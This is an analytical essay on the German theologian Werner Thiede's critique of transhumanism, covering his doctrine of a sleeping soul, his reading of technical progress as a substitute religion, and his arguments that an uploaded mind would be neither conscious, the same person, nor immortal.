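# Werner Thiede's theological critique of transhumanism and digital immortality

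## Thiede's writings and his view of the soul after death

Werner Thiede, born in 1955, is a German Lutheran pastor and systematic theologian, a scholar of the content and coherence of Christian doctrine. He argues that the technical conquest of death imagined by transhumanists is a worldly version of Christian salvation and cannot deliver what it promises. He came to the subject from the study of religious movements. After an assistantship in Regensburg, he received his doctorate in Munich in 1990. According to an author note from the Evangelische Zentralstelle für Weltanschauungsfragen (EZW), the Protestant church office that studies sects, esoteric groups and other worldviews, he worked there, in Stuttgart, from 1991 to 1996. He then held a research post on contemporary religious culture in Bayreuth and later edited Bavaria's Protestant Sunday newspaper. He is now a retired pastor of the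 Bavarian Lutheran church and an adjunct professor at the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg.

Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to go beyond present human limits, including ageing and death. Anna Puzio describes it as a young movement, strongest in the English-speaking world. By her account, its members start from Darwin's idea that the human species has evolved and is still evolving, and they argue that humans can now direct their own development and therefore should. Life extension, the most modest of the hopes that concern Thiede, is the use of medicine and biotechnology to slow or stop ageing. A cyborg is a human being with machine parts in the body or brain. Mind uploading goes further. Engineers would copy the structure and activity of a person's brain to a computer, where the person's mind would continue. Digital immortality is the general name for the hope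 of living on after bodily death as a program, an avatar or an uploaded mind.

Posthumanism here means the view that humans will or should give way to beings that are no longer human. Inken Prohl (2022), reviewing Oliver Krüger's *Virtualität und Unsterblichkeit*, notes that some writers use both "transhumanism" and "posthumanism" for the view that human beings are a curse on the planet and should be abolished. In *Im Namen des Fortschritts*, Thiede (2023) distinguishes posthumanists, who regard the human being as provisional, from transhumanists, who still see something of value there and want to build on it. But he doubts that this distinction holds. He interprets the prefix "trans" through Hegel's verb *aufheben*, which can mean to preserve, to lift up and to cancel, and he thinks that people who set no end to improvement will sooner or later cancel the human being.

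### Two bodies of work

Death is one of Thiede's older subjects. In 1991 he published *Auferstehung der Toten – Hoffnung ohne Attraktivität?* ("Resurrection of the dead: a hope without appeal?"), a study of the basic structure of Christian hope and its neglect in religious education. The booklet *Warum ich nicht an Reinkarnation glaube* ("Why I do not believe in reincarnation", 1997) grew out of a lecture at an esoteric congress, where he was the only one to speak against the idea. "Der tabuisierte Tod" (2012) is an article on the modern taboo around death. His main treatment of the afterlife is *Unsterblichkeit der Seele?* ("Immortality of the soul?", 2021; second edition 2022). In 2023 he published *Himmlisch wohnen* ("Dwelling in heaven"), a short book for general readers.

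The other part is about digital technology. *Digitaler Turmbau zu Babel* ("The digital Tower of Babel", 2015) discusses technical immortality from page 146 onwards. Thiede discussed the subject briefly that July in *Digitale Revolution und Kirche* (2015), a Sunday-morning talk on the public radio station Deutschlandfunk, and much more fully in *Von der Fortschrittsambivalenz zur digitalen Fortschrittsfalle* (2019), a guest lecture at a theological college in Giessen on 22 February 2019. The newspaper *Die Tagespost* printed his article "Gott wurde Mensch – wozu will der Mensch Gott werden?" ("God became man: why does man want to become God?") in March 2022, and his essay *Im Namen des Fortschritts* appeared in the journal *Briefe* in 2023. He also wrote a chapter, "Der digitale 'Turmbau zu Babel'", for a collected volume on transhumanism by Cullen, Hartfiel and colleagues. In the same volume,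 Cardinal Gerhard Müller contrasts "atheistic posthumanism" with the Christian picture of humanity. Thiede's wider criticism of digitalisation includes contested claims that mobile-phone radiation harms health.

More recently, Thiede has returned to doctrine. His university profile lists a 2024 article on whether Protestants and Catholics can share an eschatology, 25 years after their joint declaration on justification, and a review from the same year of Wolfgang Huber's ethics of digitalisation. The RelBib catalogue lists an essay on near-death research among his newest titles.

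A footnote in Thiede's 2023 essay connects the two parts. He writes that even if someone outwitted death digitally for a while, the result would be neither real immortality nor resurrection, and the footnote to "resurrection" refers the reader to his books on the soul and on heaven. His critique therefore depends on a prior account of what immortality and resurrection are. That account belongs to eschatology, the Christian teaching about the last things (death, resurrection, judgement and the kingdom of God).

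### What the word "soul" means

In the radio talk, Thiede distinguishes two meanings of "soul" and finds the beginnings of both in the Bible. In the first, the soul is the inwardness and life force of a person who moves about in this world and is more or less aware of being transient. Modern psychology uses the Greek word *psyche* for this meaning. In the second, the soul is a latent awareness of being related to and dependent on God, who offers eternal life. Thiede adds that religious people understand the soul as having a depth that reaches beyond earthly life.

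That last step does not follow from what comes before it. A person could depend on God, and dimly know it, and still cease to exist at death. Thiede supplies the missing premise in the 1997 booklet, where he says he believes that God has a unique relation to each person, which will last until God gives the person a new and perfected body. Together, the two texts seem to suggest that what lasts is a bond God maintains, and that the soul is the human being in that bond rather than an indestructible substance in the body. This also explains why Thiede is unimpressed by talk of storing the soul on a hard disk, since a record of memories and habits would belong only to the first meaning of "soul".

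### The case for total death

Thiede's belief in a soul that survives death puts him at odds with much of modern Protestant theology. For most of Christian history, few Christians disputed the immortality of the soul, the doctrine that something of the person survives the death of the body. Reiner Vogels (1997), in *Die Unsterblichkeit der Seele*, calls it part of the "iron ration" of the faith from the first Christians to the twentieth century. He writes that within a few decades after the First World War, theologians came to regard it as a leftover of Greek and therefore pagan thought. The doctrine of total death (*Ganztod*) replaced it, holding that the whole person dies and lives again only because God raises them. By the 1960s, a reviewer of Ansgar Ahlbrecht's *Tod und Unsterblichkeit in der evangelischen Theologie der Gegenwart* (1964) reported that a large share of Protestant theologians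 held this view and that many pastors preached it.

One good reason to reject the immortality of the soul is the difference between Plato and Paul, which Christian Herrmann sets out in some detail in *Der unsterbliche Mensch*. For Plato, the soul is the real human being. The body distracts it with the senses and ties it to earthly desires, so the philosopher practises dying every day, and death completes the soul's release. In the New Testament, death is the last enemy, which God has to defeat (1 Corinthians 15:26). If the best part of a person survives death unharmed, there is little left for God to defeat, and resurrection seems optional for people who already have eternal life.

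The second reason is that an immortal soul would be exempt from the sentence of death for sin. Paul calls death the wages of sin (Romans 6:23), and on this view the sentence falls on the whole human being. Another reason is that belief in an immortal soul can look like wishful thinking. Feuerbach, Marx and Nietzsche had accused believers of projecting their own longings onto heaven. A theologian who gives up the immortal soul can say that Christian hope rests only on what God promises to do, not on anything in human nature. This has an added appeal for Lutherans, since they hold that God accepts people by grace, without any contribution of theirs, and the dead can contribute nothing.

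Vogels wants to restore the older doctrine, and Herrmann assesses his replies to objections. Vogels answers the argument from judgement by saying that people who no longer believe in a surviving soul soon stop expecting a judgement as well. Herrmann does not think so much depends on one word, because the liberal theologians of the nineteenth century kept immortality and still turned Christianity towards this world. He accepts Vogels's reply to the charge of wishful thinking, which is that immortality need not be good news. Plato himself used it to argue that people will have to answer for their lives.

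The strongest reply is that the person who rises must be the same person who died. The New Testament repeatedly calls death a sleep (for example 1 Thessalonians 4:13 and John 11:11), and a sleeping person still exists. Vogels concludes that some core of the person must continue, and that talk of the immortal soul is meant to secure this identity. Resurrection is a promise to a particular person. If nothing of that person exists between death and the last day, then on the last day God creates someone who matches the dead person in every respect, and it is an open question whether this is the same person or a perfect likeness. If the promise is to be kept, something of the person has to exist in between.

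A defender of total death can answer that God bridges the gap between death and resurrection. God knows the dead by name, and if God calls a person back, that same person returns. This may satisfy a believer, but it makes identity depend wholly on who does the recreating. It gives no reason, apart from the maker, why a perfect copy would not be the original. Thiede avoids this difficulty because he requires a soul that really continues, and he can require the same of an uploaded mind.

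### A sleeping soul and a new body

Thiede's 2021 book *Unsterblichkeit der Seele?* sets out how he thinks the soul continues after death. Gunther Wenz (2021), an emeritus professor who heads the Pannenberg research centre at the Munich School of Philosophy, describes the argument closely in a review. By his account, Thiede denies that the soul dies with the body and holds that it falls asleep. The idea comes from remarks of Luther's that Thiede wants to revive. A sleeper remains himself without being conscious of himself, so the person's identity survives death. A sleeper also doesn't notice time passing, so the wait until the last day passes in an instant for the soul, however long it is. This helps with an old puzzle in eschatology about how each person's death fits together with a resurrection that comes to everyone at the end of history.

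But the sleep cannot be completely blank, because then nothing would distinguish it from death, and the dispute with the idea of total death would only be about wording. Thiede therefore speaks of a "filled sleep" with dreamlike sequences. Wenz has the impression that Thiede means this as a description of reality and not just as a metaphor.

Thiede also looks for signs of continuity on this side of death. He reviews parapsychology, near-death research and the thesis that dying is a drawn-out process. He is sceptical on the whole, but sees clear indications of some continuity within the break that death makes. He rejects spiritism, theosophy and reincarnation. The experiences he considers occur in half-conscious or unconscious states, which he thinks does not weaken his case because he expects to find a sleeping soul. But such a loose prediction is easy to satisfy. People who report near-death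 experiences did not die, or did not stay dead, so their reports are evidence about dying and cannot show whether anything follows it. Thiede's theological argument about identity is stronger than the empirical one and does not depend on it.

Christians also hope for more than survival. Wenz reports that for Thiede the soul comes to itself, and to awareness of the world to come, only when it is reunited with its body in the general resurrection. In the 1997 booklet, Thiede says that "flesh" in the Bible has less to do with matter as opposed to spirit than with being a creature as opposed to being the creator. Christians who confess the resurrection of the flesh expect God's Spirit to fill the whole alienated cosmos at the end of history, and this includes a perfected bodily existence for human beings and their fellow creatures. They need not picture graves opening and remains joining up again.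 They hope for a future new heaven and new earth rather than a separate world of spirits above.

In Thiede's account, the soul preserves the person until the resurrection, and salvation consists in the resurrection. This reverses Plato's order by treating the bodiless state as the incomplete one.

### Why it all depends on God

In Wenz's summary of the book, the soul survives by virtue of its own immortality. Thiede's other texts rule out the inference that God therefore has nothing to do until the last day. In Giessen he said that any human immortality and effective victory over death would have to come "from God alone". In the 2023 essay he describes God as the only one who can give immortality, resurrection and true freedom. Yet he also writes there, without this qualification, that philosophy and religion have always known of the immortality of the soul. The two statements are consistent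 only if the soul's immortality is itself a gift that God grants and sustains.

His case against reincarnation supports that reading. In 1997 he objects to the idea of a soul that has always existed. Such a soul stands above the perishable world from the start, which Thiede thinks makes it divine or nearly so. It then purifies itself over many lives, with occasional help from grace, and becomes its own redeemer. Reincarnation also raises a problem of identity, because if I live many times, it is unclear who "I" am, and in some Buddhist schools nobody is left at the end to enjoy the result. Thiede instead holds that each person has one earthly life, as in Hebrews 9:27, and a completion that the person cannot bring about. He writes that human beings cannot free the cosmos from transience, which remains the work of the one who made everything.

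Thiede understands eternal life as communion with a God who loves unconditionally, and nobody can manufacture someone else's love. He also argues that everything inside the perishable universe will perish with it, including machines. The first reason presupposes faith in God, but an atheist can assess the second, which is the one Thiede uses against the engineers.

### What reviewers accepted and disputed

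Wenz takes the book seriously and accepts parts of it. He finds it understandable that Thiede wants to distinguish sleep from total unconsciousness. He also observes that Thiede is more assured when criticising other positions than when building his own, and he welcomes the hesitant wording of the constructive chapters because it leaves the proposal open to questions.

One of these questions is whether a sleeping soul can have any experiences between death and the last day. Another is whether hell is eternal. Thiede expects a painful but healing judgement and thinks that God's grace, which will then be plain to everyone, probably rules out an eternal hell. He knows that this departs from his church's own confession, the Augsburg Confession of 1530, but argues that it follows the deepest impulses of Luther's theology, which Luther himself failed to carry through. Herrmann, writing about universal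 salvation in general, criticises the idea harshly. He argues that theologians who teach that everyone is saved in the end no longer take human guilt fully seriously, so that in their account death is played down rather than overcome by God.

Thiede's position on purgatory has also changed. In 1997 he insisted that the New Testament contains no purgatory, no lasting process of purification in the next world, and he faulted Catholic theologians influenced by Karl Rahner for coming too close to reincarnation on this point. In the passages Wenz quotes from 2021, he allows for "a kind of 'purgatory'" at the moment of death, a cleansing of the inner person that perhaps grows in a way beyond time. He could reconcile the two positions by saying that a moment is not a process, but this is harder to argue if the cleansing "grows".

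Wenz's main objection asks whether Thiede takes away the unconditional seriousness of earthly life by not letting it end. Wenz suggests that a finite life should seek its completion in God alone, whereas Thiede prolongs it past death and moves what is decisive for it from consciousness into sleep. Although Wenz does not draw the parallel, his objection resembles Thiede's own charge that transhumanists want to extend a life that ought to find its fulfilment in God. Thiede has a partial answer, since his sleeping soul gains no extra years, pursues no projects and does not feel time pass. But this answer becomes weaker the more he attributes to the sleep in order to keep it distinct from death.

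Readers outside the academic debate have been less troubled. In a review of *Himmlisch wohnen*, Michael Wildberger (2023) starts from the position that nobody, including theologians, can know for certain whether life goes on after death. He praises the popular book because Thiede does not lecture his readers. Its central image is moving house, and one chapter discusses where people stay between death and resurrection.

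## Technical progress as a secular promise of salvation

Thiede explains the promise of digital immortality historically. In the Giessen lecture he argues that people in the modern age stopped waiting for the kingdom of God and set about building it, and that the attempt to defeat death by computer belongs to this project. Thiede spreads the argument over the first half of the lecture, among remarks on plastic waste and mobile-phone masts. In order, the steps are:

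1. The Bible contains no belief in steady progress. Its history of salvation goes up and down, each rise comes from God, and earthly history ends in catastrophe.
2. Belief in progress began with the modern age, which consciously turned the promised kingdom of God into a worldly goal. Thiede takes this from the philosopher Karl Löwith.
3. Enlightenment and Romantic philosophers then declared progress endless. According to the physicist and philosopher Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, modern science and technology thereby transfer an attribute of God to the world.
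4. Immanuel Kant held that human beings can reach the highest good only through endless progress, and concluded that they must be immortal.
5. People who believe in endless technical progress will therefore also expect technology to defeat death.
6. Digitalisation, which offers this victory, necessarily becomes a substitute religion (*Ersatzreligion*), Thiede's term for a worldly belief that takes over the functions of religion.

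### From the kingdom of God to endless life

Thiede relies mostly on Löwith, who argued in *Weltgeschichte und Heilsgeschehen* (1953) that modern philosophers of history kept the biblical idea of a final fulfilment but no longer expected God to bring it about. Thiede cites the book in a single footnote, without a page number, and does not argue for the thesis himself. He also does not mention that Löwith stopped short of recommending a return to Christian hope and had more sympathy for the Greeks, who looked for no final goal in history.

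As an example of modern faith in progress, Thiede quotes the industrialist Werner von Siemens, who told a congress of German scientists in 1886 that research and invention would ennoble humanity and make people happier. Siemens was answering critics who asked whether machines would make workers less free. The speech is good evidence of nineteenth-century optimism, but the quoted lines don't refer to the kingdom of God, so they cannot show where that optimism came from. Thiede cites a Wikipedia article for his list of philosophers who taught endless progress, from Hobbes and Leibniz to Schelling.

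The step from Kant to the computer is the weakest. In the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), Kant argues that the moral law demands a will in complete agreement with it. No human being achieves this at any moment of life, so we can only approach it endlessly. That requires the same person to go on existing for ever, since nobody can become good on someone else's behalf. Technical progress doesn't require this, because engineers can continue the work of dead colleagues. Kant also describes progress across generations in his 1784 essay on universal history, where he writes of rational beings who all die while their species is immortal and goes on developing. So a person can believe in endless technical progress without expecting anyone to defeat death.

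Thiede could repair this step in his argument by considering why transhumanists want progress. In the late 1990s Max More, founder of the Extropy Institute, put "perpetual progress" first among his Extropian Principles and counted an indefinite lifespan as part of it. Like Kant, he meant the endless development of the individual, although he cared about intelligence and effectiveness rather than holiness. For transhumanists like More, wanting endless progress does include wanting not to die.

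Immortality is only one of the religious traits that Thiede finds in digitalisation. Following the psychoanalyst Erik Erikson, he holds that people have a basic trust, which they traditionally expressed in faith in God. He thinks many now place this trust in technology. Believers in progress also treat cultural pessimists as heretics. Thiede quotes the philosopher Georg Picht, who observed in 1969 that most scientists reacted like believers hearing blasphemy when someone doubted that people should make everything they can make.

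### The repression of death

Thiede also has a psychological explanation. People who control more and more of the world find it hard to bear that they still have to die, so they avoid the subject. Thiede supports this with Freud's remark that the unconscious has no concept of negation, so it does not believe in its own death and behaves as if it were immortal. He also adopts the anthropologist Ernest Becker's thesis that all culture arose from the attempt to cope with the fear of death. In high-tech culture, people now try to overcome death itself as well as pushing the thought of it aside. Thiede even suspects that the mass move into virtual worlds is fundamentally a flight from the mortal body.

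Thiede's diagnosis that transhumanists repress death is hard to reconcile with how some of them behave. Someone who signs a contract to have their body frozen after death has probably thought about dying more than most people. Thiede can reply that they repress the inevitability of death, but this presupposes that death is inevitable, which is the point in dispute.

A bigger difficulty is that both of his authorities apply the same explanation to religion. In the 1915 essay Thiede quotes, Freud traces belief in souls and an afterlife to what early humans felt beside the corpse of someone they loved. Becker is more sympathetic to religion but also counts it among the ways people deny death. If fear of death discredits the hope of uploading, it also discredits Thiede's belief in a sleeping soul. He would have to say that a hope can be true whatever fears lie behind it, but people who hope to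 be uploaded can say the same.

### Babel and the future that comes from God

Thiede's lecture again uses the Tower of Babel, which gave his 2015 book its title, as an image of technical ambition. In Genesis 11, people build a tower with its top in the sky to make a name for themselves, and God confuses their language and scatters them. Thiede says that digitalisation, with its titanic beginnings, threatens to fail on a similar scale. Van Oorschot (2023), in *Theologische Positionen zu Transhumanismus und KI*, quotes the Old Testament scholar Manfred Oeming, who makes the same comparison for superintelligence and adds that God would have to climb a long way down even to reach the cyborgs.

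The image of Babel fits the charge of pride better than it fits the claim that technology cannot defeat death. God intervenes at Babel because otherwise nothing the builders plan will be impossible for them (Genesis 11:6). Their project fails because God stops it, whereas Thiede thinks the digital project would fail on its own.

Thiede contrasts the future that people make with one that comes from God. He says Paul's cry "Death, where is your sting?" (1 Corinthians 15:55) is possible only where people hope for resurrection as a gift. He thinks this hope should protect Christians against technical promises of salvation, which in his view are used to justify the risks of new technology. For Thiede, God's coming also brings judgement. He argues that because believers in progress do not reckon with it, they imagine they can put feasibility before human dignity, precaution and love of neighbour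 without being punished.

That still leaves open what people may do in the meantime. There was a similar dispute about environmental work in parishes. The theologian Ralf Frisch had complained that the church now professes faith that human action, rather than God's, will redeem the world. In the month of the lecture, Jürgen Harder and Wolfgang Schürger replied in the Bavarian pastors' Korrespondenzblatt (2019) that parishes care for the earth because they trust God to preserve it and know that they will not save it themselves.

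A doctor working on ageing could say the same, so Thiede needs to distinguish relieving suffering from seizing the kingdom of God. He suggests that technology becomes dangerous when it stops meeting practical needs and starts providing luxuries such as the smart home. This criterion is little help with death, since overcoming death is hardly a luxury of that sort.

### Two meanings of secularisation

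Thiede uses "secularisation" in two senses without separating them. When he follows Löwith, it means that people transfer religious ideas to worldly objects. In a footnote citing Max Weber, Ernst Troeltsch and more recent sociologists, it means that religion gradually loses its hold on society and on individual lives. In his account, people need a substitute for religion because this decline has cost them the habit of thinking beyond death, which makes death the weak point of a worldly life, and the substitute takes a religious form because they transfer religious ideas to it.

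Churches can lose members while Christian hopes move elsewhere, but each change needs its own evidence. Falling church attendance does not show that a programmer's hopes derive from the Bible. Tracing those hopes to the Bible would not show that religion is disappearing, and might even suggest that it survives in another form.

The philosopher of technology Coeckelbergh, in *Transzendenzmaschinen*, takes roughly this second view. He doubts the decline and follows Bronislaw Szerszynski, who sees the modern secular world, including its science and technology, as a product of Western religious history. Coeckelbergh compares uploading with the longing for immortality in the monotheistic religions, and with Platonism and Gnosticism, whose followers wanted to free the soul from the prison of the body.

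The Platonic ancestry is awkward for Thiede because the hope for the kingdom of God includes new bodies. Uploaders who want to leave the body behind resemble Plato more than Paul, so they can hardly have inherited that hope intact. The biblical pattern better fits the "singularity", Ray Kurzweil's word for the moment when accelerating technology carries human beings beyond biology. Coeckelbergh counts this idea as apocalyptic thinking, but contrary to Thiede, he recommends a spirituality that looks for meaning within this world and accepts that people will remain vulnerable.

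### Blumenberg's reply to Löwith

Hans Blumenberg gave the best-known reply to Löwith in *Die Legitimität der Neuzeit* (1966). He objected that Löwith's concept of secularisation amounts to accusing modern people of stealing ideas from the church. Proving this would require showing that an idea remained the same after the transfer, which Blumenberg thought impossible. He argued that Christian eschatology expects an event to break into history from outside, whereas people project progress forward from what they have already achieved.

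Blumenberg traced the idea of progress to modest beginnings. Astronomers had to combine observations over many lifetimes, and seventeenth-century writers argued over whether they could surpass the ancients. Progress took on religious proportions only later, when philosophers used it to answer a question left over from Christianity about the meaning of history as a whole. Blumenberg called this "reoccupation", meaning that a new idea moves into an old position. He also disputed von Weizsäcker's claim about infinity, arguing that endless progress expresses disappointment more than presumption, since each generation must accept that it will not see the goal.

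Thiede is vulnerable here because the more he stresses that Christian hope is different, in that nobody can make God's future, the harder it is to say that engineers have the same hope in worldly form. He has an answer in the case of death, because an end to dying is recognisably the same promise whether it comes from God or from a company. Digital immortality is therefore a better example than progress in general of a religious hope transferred into secular form. Thiede could also accept Blumenberg's account of reoccupation and keep his own conclusion, since a substitute religion may well be something new in the position that religion once held.

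Even a proven transfer would not show that the hope is false, because an idea's origin does not determine whether it is true. Thiede has his own reasons to agree, since he defends the immortal soul even though the theologians who taught total death dismissed it as a Greek import.

Belief in an almighty God gave Christians a reason to expect the end of death. Someone who keeps the expectation but drops God needs another reason of comparable strength, and the steady improvement of computers is not obviously one. This is the most useful point in Thiede's historical argument, but it shows only that transhumanists need evidence, which they may or may not be able to provide.

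### Whether transhumanism is a religion

Many transhumanists deny that transhumanism is a religion. In *The Transhumanist FAQ* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who then led the World Transhumanist Association, concedes that it may serve some of the same functions, such as giving people a sense of purpose. He denies that it is a religion, because transhumanists rely on reason and science and want to realise their hopes in this world. Others distance themselves less from religion. Coeckelbergh mentions James Hughes, who considers religious and transhumanist views compatible.

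Thiede can accept most of Bostrom's answer, since "substitute religion" refers to the functions a belief serves. How informative the label is depends on the definition of religion behind it. Latzer (2026), in *Wie die Techno-Religion unsere Welt verzaubert*, describes an implicit religion without church or community, which its believers often don't notice. Under so wide a definition, a transhumanist's denial is no evidence against the description, and it is hard to see what would be. The Lucerne ethicist Peter Kirchschlaeger sets a stricter test. According to the University of Lucerne's *Belief in the Sacred Super AI* (2026), he rejects the term "techno-religion" for belief in an all-knowing superintelligence because it offers no personal relationship with the divine. Thiede would probably agree and say that this is why he calls it a substitute.

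Oliver Krüger, a scholar of religion whose book Thiede cites in its first edition (2004), traces transhumanism to a much more mixed set of sources, only some of them Christian. In the second edition (2019), these include the idea of man as a machine, cybernetics, the fear that life in the universe will run down, theories of evolution, and science fiction. Krüger also includes the Jesuit Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, who thought the cosmos was moving towards a divine end point called Omega.

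Krüger also observes that religious and secular elements in theories of progress now mix more than they used to, which does not fit a one-way shift from religious to secular thinking. He shares Thiede's distrust of the idea that progress is a law. He notes that life expectancy in the United States was falling for the third year running while Kurzweil's followers there announced that superintelligence was near.

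The theologian Oliver Dürr is closer to Thiede. In *Homo Novus* (2021), as van Oorschot summarises it, Dürr presents transhumanism as the direct opposite of Christianity and as a powerful political programme directed at human life itself. Transhumanists want to extend and improve finite life without limit, whereas Christians expect God to complete it. Dürr calls this Christian hope *Vollendlichkeit*, a blend of the German words for completion and finitude.

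The distinction between more life and completed life is clearer than Thiede's contrast between making and receiving, because it would still hold if God granted the extra years. But it also supports Blumenberg, because if the two differ in kind, transhumanists have not simply taken over the Christian hope.

### Theologians and their mirror

Theological writing on these subjects has grown quickly. Van Oorschot counts nearly 300 titles from three years in the database IxTheo, and finds eleven recurring themes in the German debate:

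- humans as creators of the machine
- the humanlike machine
- the machinelike human
- the end of social life
- the end of responsible action
- the end of freedom
- machines' control of reality
- the end of a view of the world as creation
- the abolition of death
- the singularity
- transhumanism as religion or ideology

The last three are prominent in writing on transhumanism and nearly absent from writing on AI. Van Oorschot finds that theologians describe the technology in general terms and seldom connect it with particular uses. Their pictures of AI draw more on their doctrines of God and humanity than on current systems. She calls this a "mirror imagination", in which theologians see their own view of the human being in the machine. The theologian Peter Dabrock, whom she quotes, thinks transhumanist debates verge on fantasy and distract from more pressing problems. He wants theologians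 to ask instead about matters such as who controls people's data.

Van Oorschot does not discuss Thiede, and her finding fits him only in part. Much of his Giessen lecture concerns particular technologies, including 5G networks, apps that spy on their users and autonomous weapons. But on digital immortality he is as untechnical as the theologians she describes. He reports that its promoters expect it within a quarter of a century, but does not explain how they mean to copy a mind. He fears that people will quietly exchange their likeness to God for a likeness to the machine, and here the mirror is easy to recognise. He can analyse what people hope for without knowing the hardware, but he would need to know more about it to judge whether the hope is well founded.

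By 2026 the religious vocabulary had spread from transhumanism to AI itself. The interview *KI* (2026) reports that the philosopher Claudia Paganini received death threats for arguing that AI is becoming a new deity, although she does not believe in it as one. In September of that year, Germany's Catholic bishops said that they see AI neither as an accelerant nor as a "messianic" saviour of the world, according to Kathpress' *Deutsche Bischöfe*. Their chairman, Heiner Wilmer, said that algorithms must not decide who gets work, education or medical treatment.

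*Künstliche Intelligenz und Transhumanismus*, a 2026 article in the Catholic monthly Herder Korrespondenz, is subtitled "Säkulare Heilsfigur?" ("Secular saviour figure?"). It calls for a shift away from asking which last ability people can still reserve for human beings. Thiede's argument about progress does not need such an ability, because it concerns what people expect from machines. Elsewhere in the lecture, though, he does rely on one, as he considers it certain that humanity will never attribute consciousness to even the most advanced computer.

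## Why an uploaded mind would not be immortal

In the Giessen lecture, Thiede needs only about a page to reject digital immortality. He gives one reason why uploading cannot work and two reasons why it would not bring immortality even if it did. With their premises written out, the arguments are:

1. An uploaded mind would have to be conscious, and no computer can be. So nobody can upload a mind.
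2. Suppose the transfer works. The program is then a replica of the person, and a replica of a person is someone else. So the person has still died.
3. Suppose the person does live on in the computer. Every computer belongs to the physical world, and that world will end. So the person will die later.

### Whether a computer could be conscious

In 2019 Thiede based the first argument on the neurologist Todd Feinberg's prediction that people will never regard a computer as conscious. But this only predicts people's opinions, and people can be wrong about what is conscious. The prediction also looks less plausible now. Thiede's own 2023 essay mentions Blake Lemoine, a former Google employee who thought that an AI could have a soul, and the computer scientist Joanna Bryson, who by Thiede's account held in 2017 that AI had long been conscious, though without feelings. Goodrich's *If a Computer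 Could Speak, We Could Not Understand It* describes a filmed discussion in which an employee of the AI company Anthropic calls it prudent to take the possibility of machine consciousness seriously. Thiede thinks that Lemoine fell for a good simulation. He may be right, but if so, people's beliefs about computers don't show whether computers are conscious.

The 2023 essay has better arguments. Thiede borrows an image from Leibniz, who imagined a thinking machine enlarged until a visitor could walk inside it, as in a mill. The visitor would find only parts pushing one another, and nothing that explained a perception.

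But a visitor to an enlarged brain would also find no perception, only cells exchanging chemicals. Leibniz accepted this and concluded in the *Monadology* (1714) that perception belongs to simple, immaterial substances and never to a machine. He counted living bodies as machines. His mill argument therefore distinguishes people from computers only if one already believes that people have an immaterial soul and computers do not.

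Functionalists identify a mental state by its role, so pain is whatever state results from injury and makes a creature flinch, complain and avoid the cause next time. No single cog or neuron plays that role, but a whole system might, whatever its material. Jansen and Klein (2022), in *Seele digital*, summarise an essay by the philosopher Georg Gasser, who starts from this view. Gasser holds that the mind always needs some material carrier, but not necessarily the biological body. He takes seriously the objection that consciousness may consist entirely of biological processes. Critics also object that a system could play every role and feel nothing, and nobody has a test that would settle the matter.

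Thiede borrows the philosopher John Searle's remark that piling up zeros and ones does not create consciousness. Searle argued in 1980 that a man who follows rules for manipulating Chinese characters could give perfect answers without understanding a word. Critics asked what would happen if the program copied every neuron of a Chinese speaker, which is more or less what uploading means. Searle replied that the man could open and close water valves in the same pattern and still not understand Chinese. Thiede leaves out this exchange, though it is the most relevant part of Searle's argument. But Searle also believed that brains produce consciousness much as stomachs digest, and that a machine with the same causal powers would be conscious too, which supports a biological account of consciousness rather than the existence of a soul.

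Thiede doesn't think it matters that many AI systems are networks of artificial neurons. He contrasts artificial intelligence with "soul" intelligence, which belongs to a person who feels responsible to others and potentially to God. In his view, AI has no unconscious, no "heart", no awareness of its own mortality and, above all, no awareness of eternity. For this last point he cites Ecclesiastes 3:11, where God puts eternity into the human heart.

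The verse is weak support, since the same chapter later says humans and animals have the same breath and go to the same place (3:19–20). Thiede's list fits chatbots better than uploads. A working copy of a pastor's brain would contain his memories of funerals, his fear of dying and his habit of prayer. Thiede would have to say that none of this is real in the copy because it has no soul.

Even a believer in souls might hesitate to accept this argument. In his 1950 paper on machine intelligence, Alan Turing responded to the objection that God gives souls only to human beings. He argued that people who built thinking machines would no more usurp God's power to create souls than parents do when they have children, since both would be providing a dwelling for a soul that God creates.

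Schärtl (2025) takes a similar approach in *Anthropologie à Dieu*, a Catholic article from Munich. He defines human beings by a relation in which God and a person attend to each other. He ties this relation to empathy, which AI so far seems to lack, but he says this lack is an empirical claim that could turn out false. God might have chosen other beings too, and Schärtl thinks embodied machines might have their own relation to God. If so, Thiede needs a further premise to get from "God calls human beings to eternal life" to "God calls no machine."

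Schärtl still objects to uploading, because he thinks a mind needs to move through the world and make part of it its own. A mind on a server could do neither, and at best it would be reduced to an "informational flicker". A robot body might answer this objection, and Schärtl allows that silicon could perhaps support an embodied mind.

A materialist can reject uploading without appealing to God. In *Unsterblichkeit 2.0*, Landgrebe and Smith (2021) argue that mind and body form a single physical system that constantly produces new elements, never settles into equilibrium and depends on its surroundings. They conclude that no computer can replace a living person, because computers can only run mathematical models and mathematics cannot model such a complex system.

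The argument is weakest in its claim about models. Landgrebe and Smith show at most that nobody can predict exactly what a given brain will do. An upload would only have to carry on in a way that belongs to the original person, without matching exactly what that person would have done next, and it is unclear how much precision that takes.

Both objections based on embodiment also create a problem for Thiede. If Landgrebe and Smith are right that the mind cannot exist apart from the body, then the sleeping soul Thiede describes cannot exist either. Schärtl sees the same difficulty for theology in general. The more theologians stress embodiment against uploading, the harder they make it to believe that anyone survives death. Thiede can say that God sustains the bodiless soul, but he can't then rule out a mind in a computer just because it lacks a body.

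### One scan, two computers

Thiede's second argument is more robust because it doesn't depend on what consciousness is. In the introduction to their volume, Jansen and Klein report that Jansen expects engineers could program a computer to respond just as a particular person does. He finds good reasons to think that the computer would not be conscious, and that even if it were, its consciousness would not be that person's.

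Thiede says that the uploaded "pseudo-soul" would be only a simulation, a replica of the individual, and that the science-fiction writer Stanisław Lem showed this in "Die Auferstehungsmaschine" ("The resurrection machine"). Judging by its date and subject, this text is the first of Lem's *Dialogi* (1957). In it, Hylas tells his friend Philonous that people will one day become immortal and that this follows from materialism. The two share their names with characters in Berkeley's dialogues, where Hylas is the materialist. Okołowski (2006), in *Paradoks wskrzeszenia z atomów*, points out that Berkeley's characters are opponents, while Lem's are both materialists, with Philonous the more prudent. Hylas is asked to imagine that he faces execution and that Philonous can build an atom-by-atom copy of him that would remember everything he remembers. If Philonous made the copy the day before the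 execution, Hylas would still have just as much reason to fear the executioner.

Lem was less sure of the result than Thiede suggests. Almost half a century later, Lem wrote that even a complete atomic blueprint would not resurrect a person, but that he himself had not understood this outcome, and he still called it a paradox. Owczarek argues, against the usual reading, that Lem also wanted to know whether and under what conditions human consciousness could move to an electronic brain.

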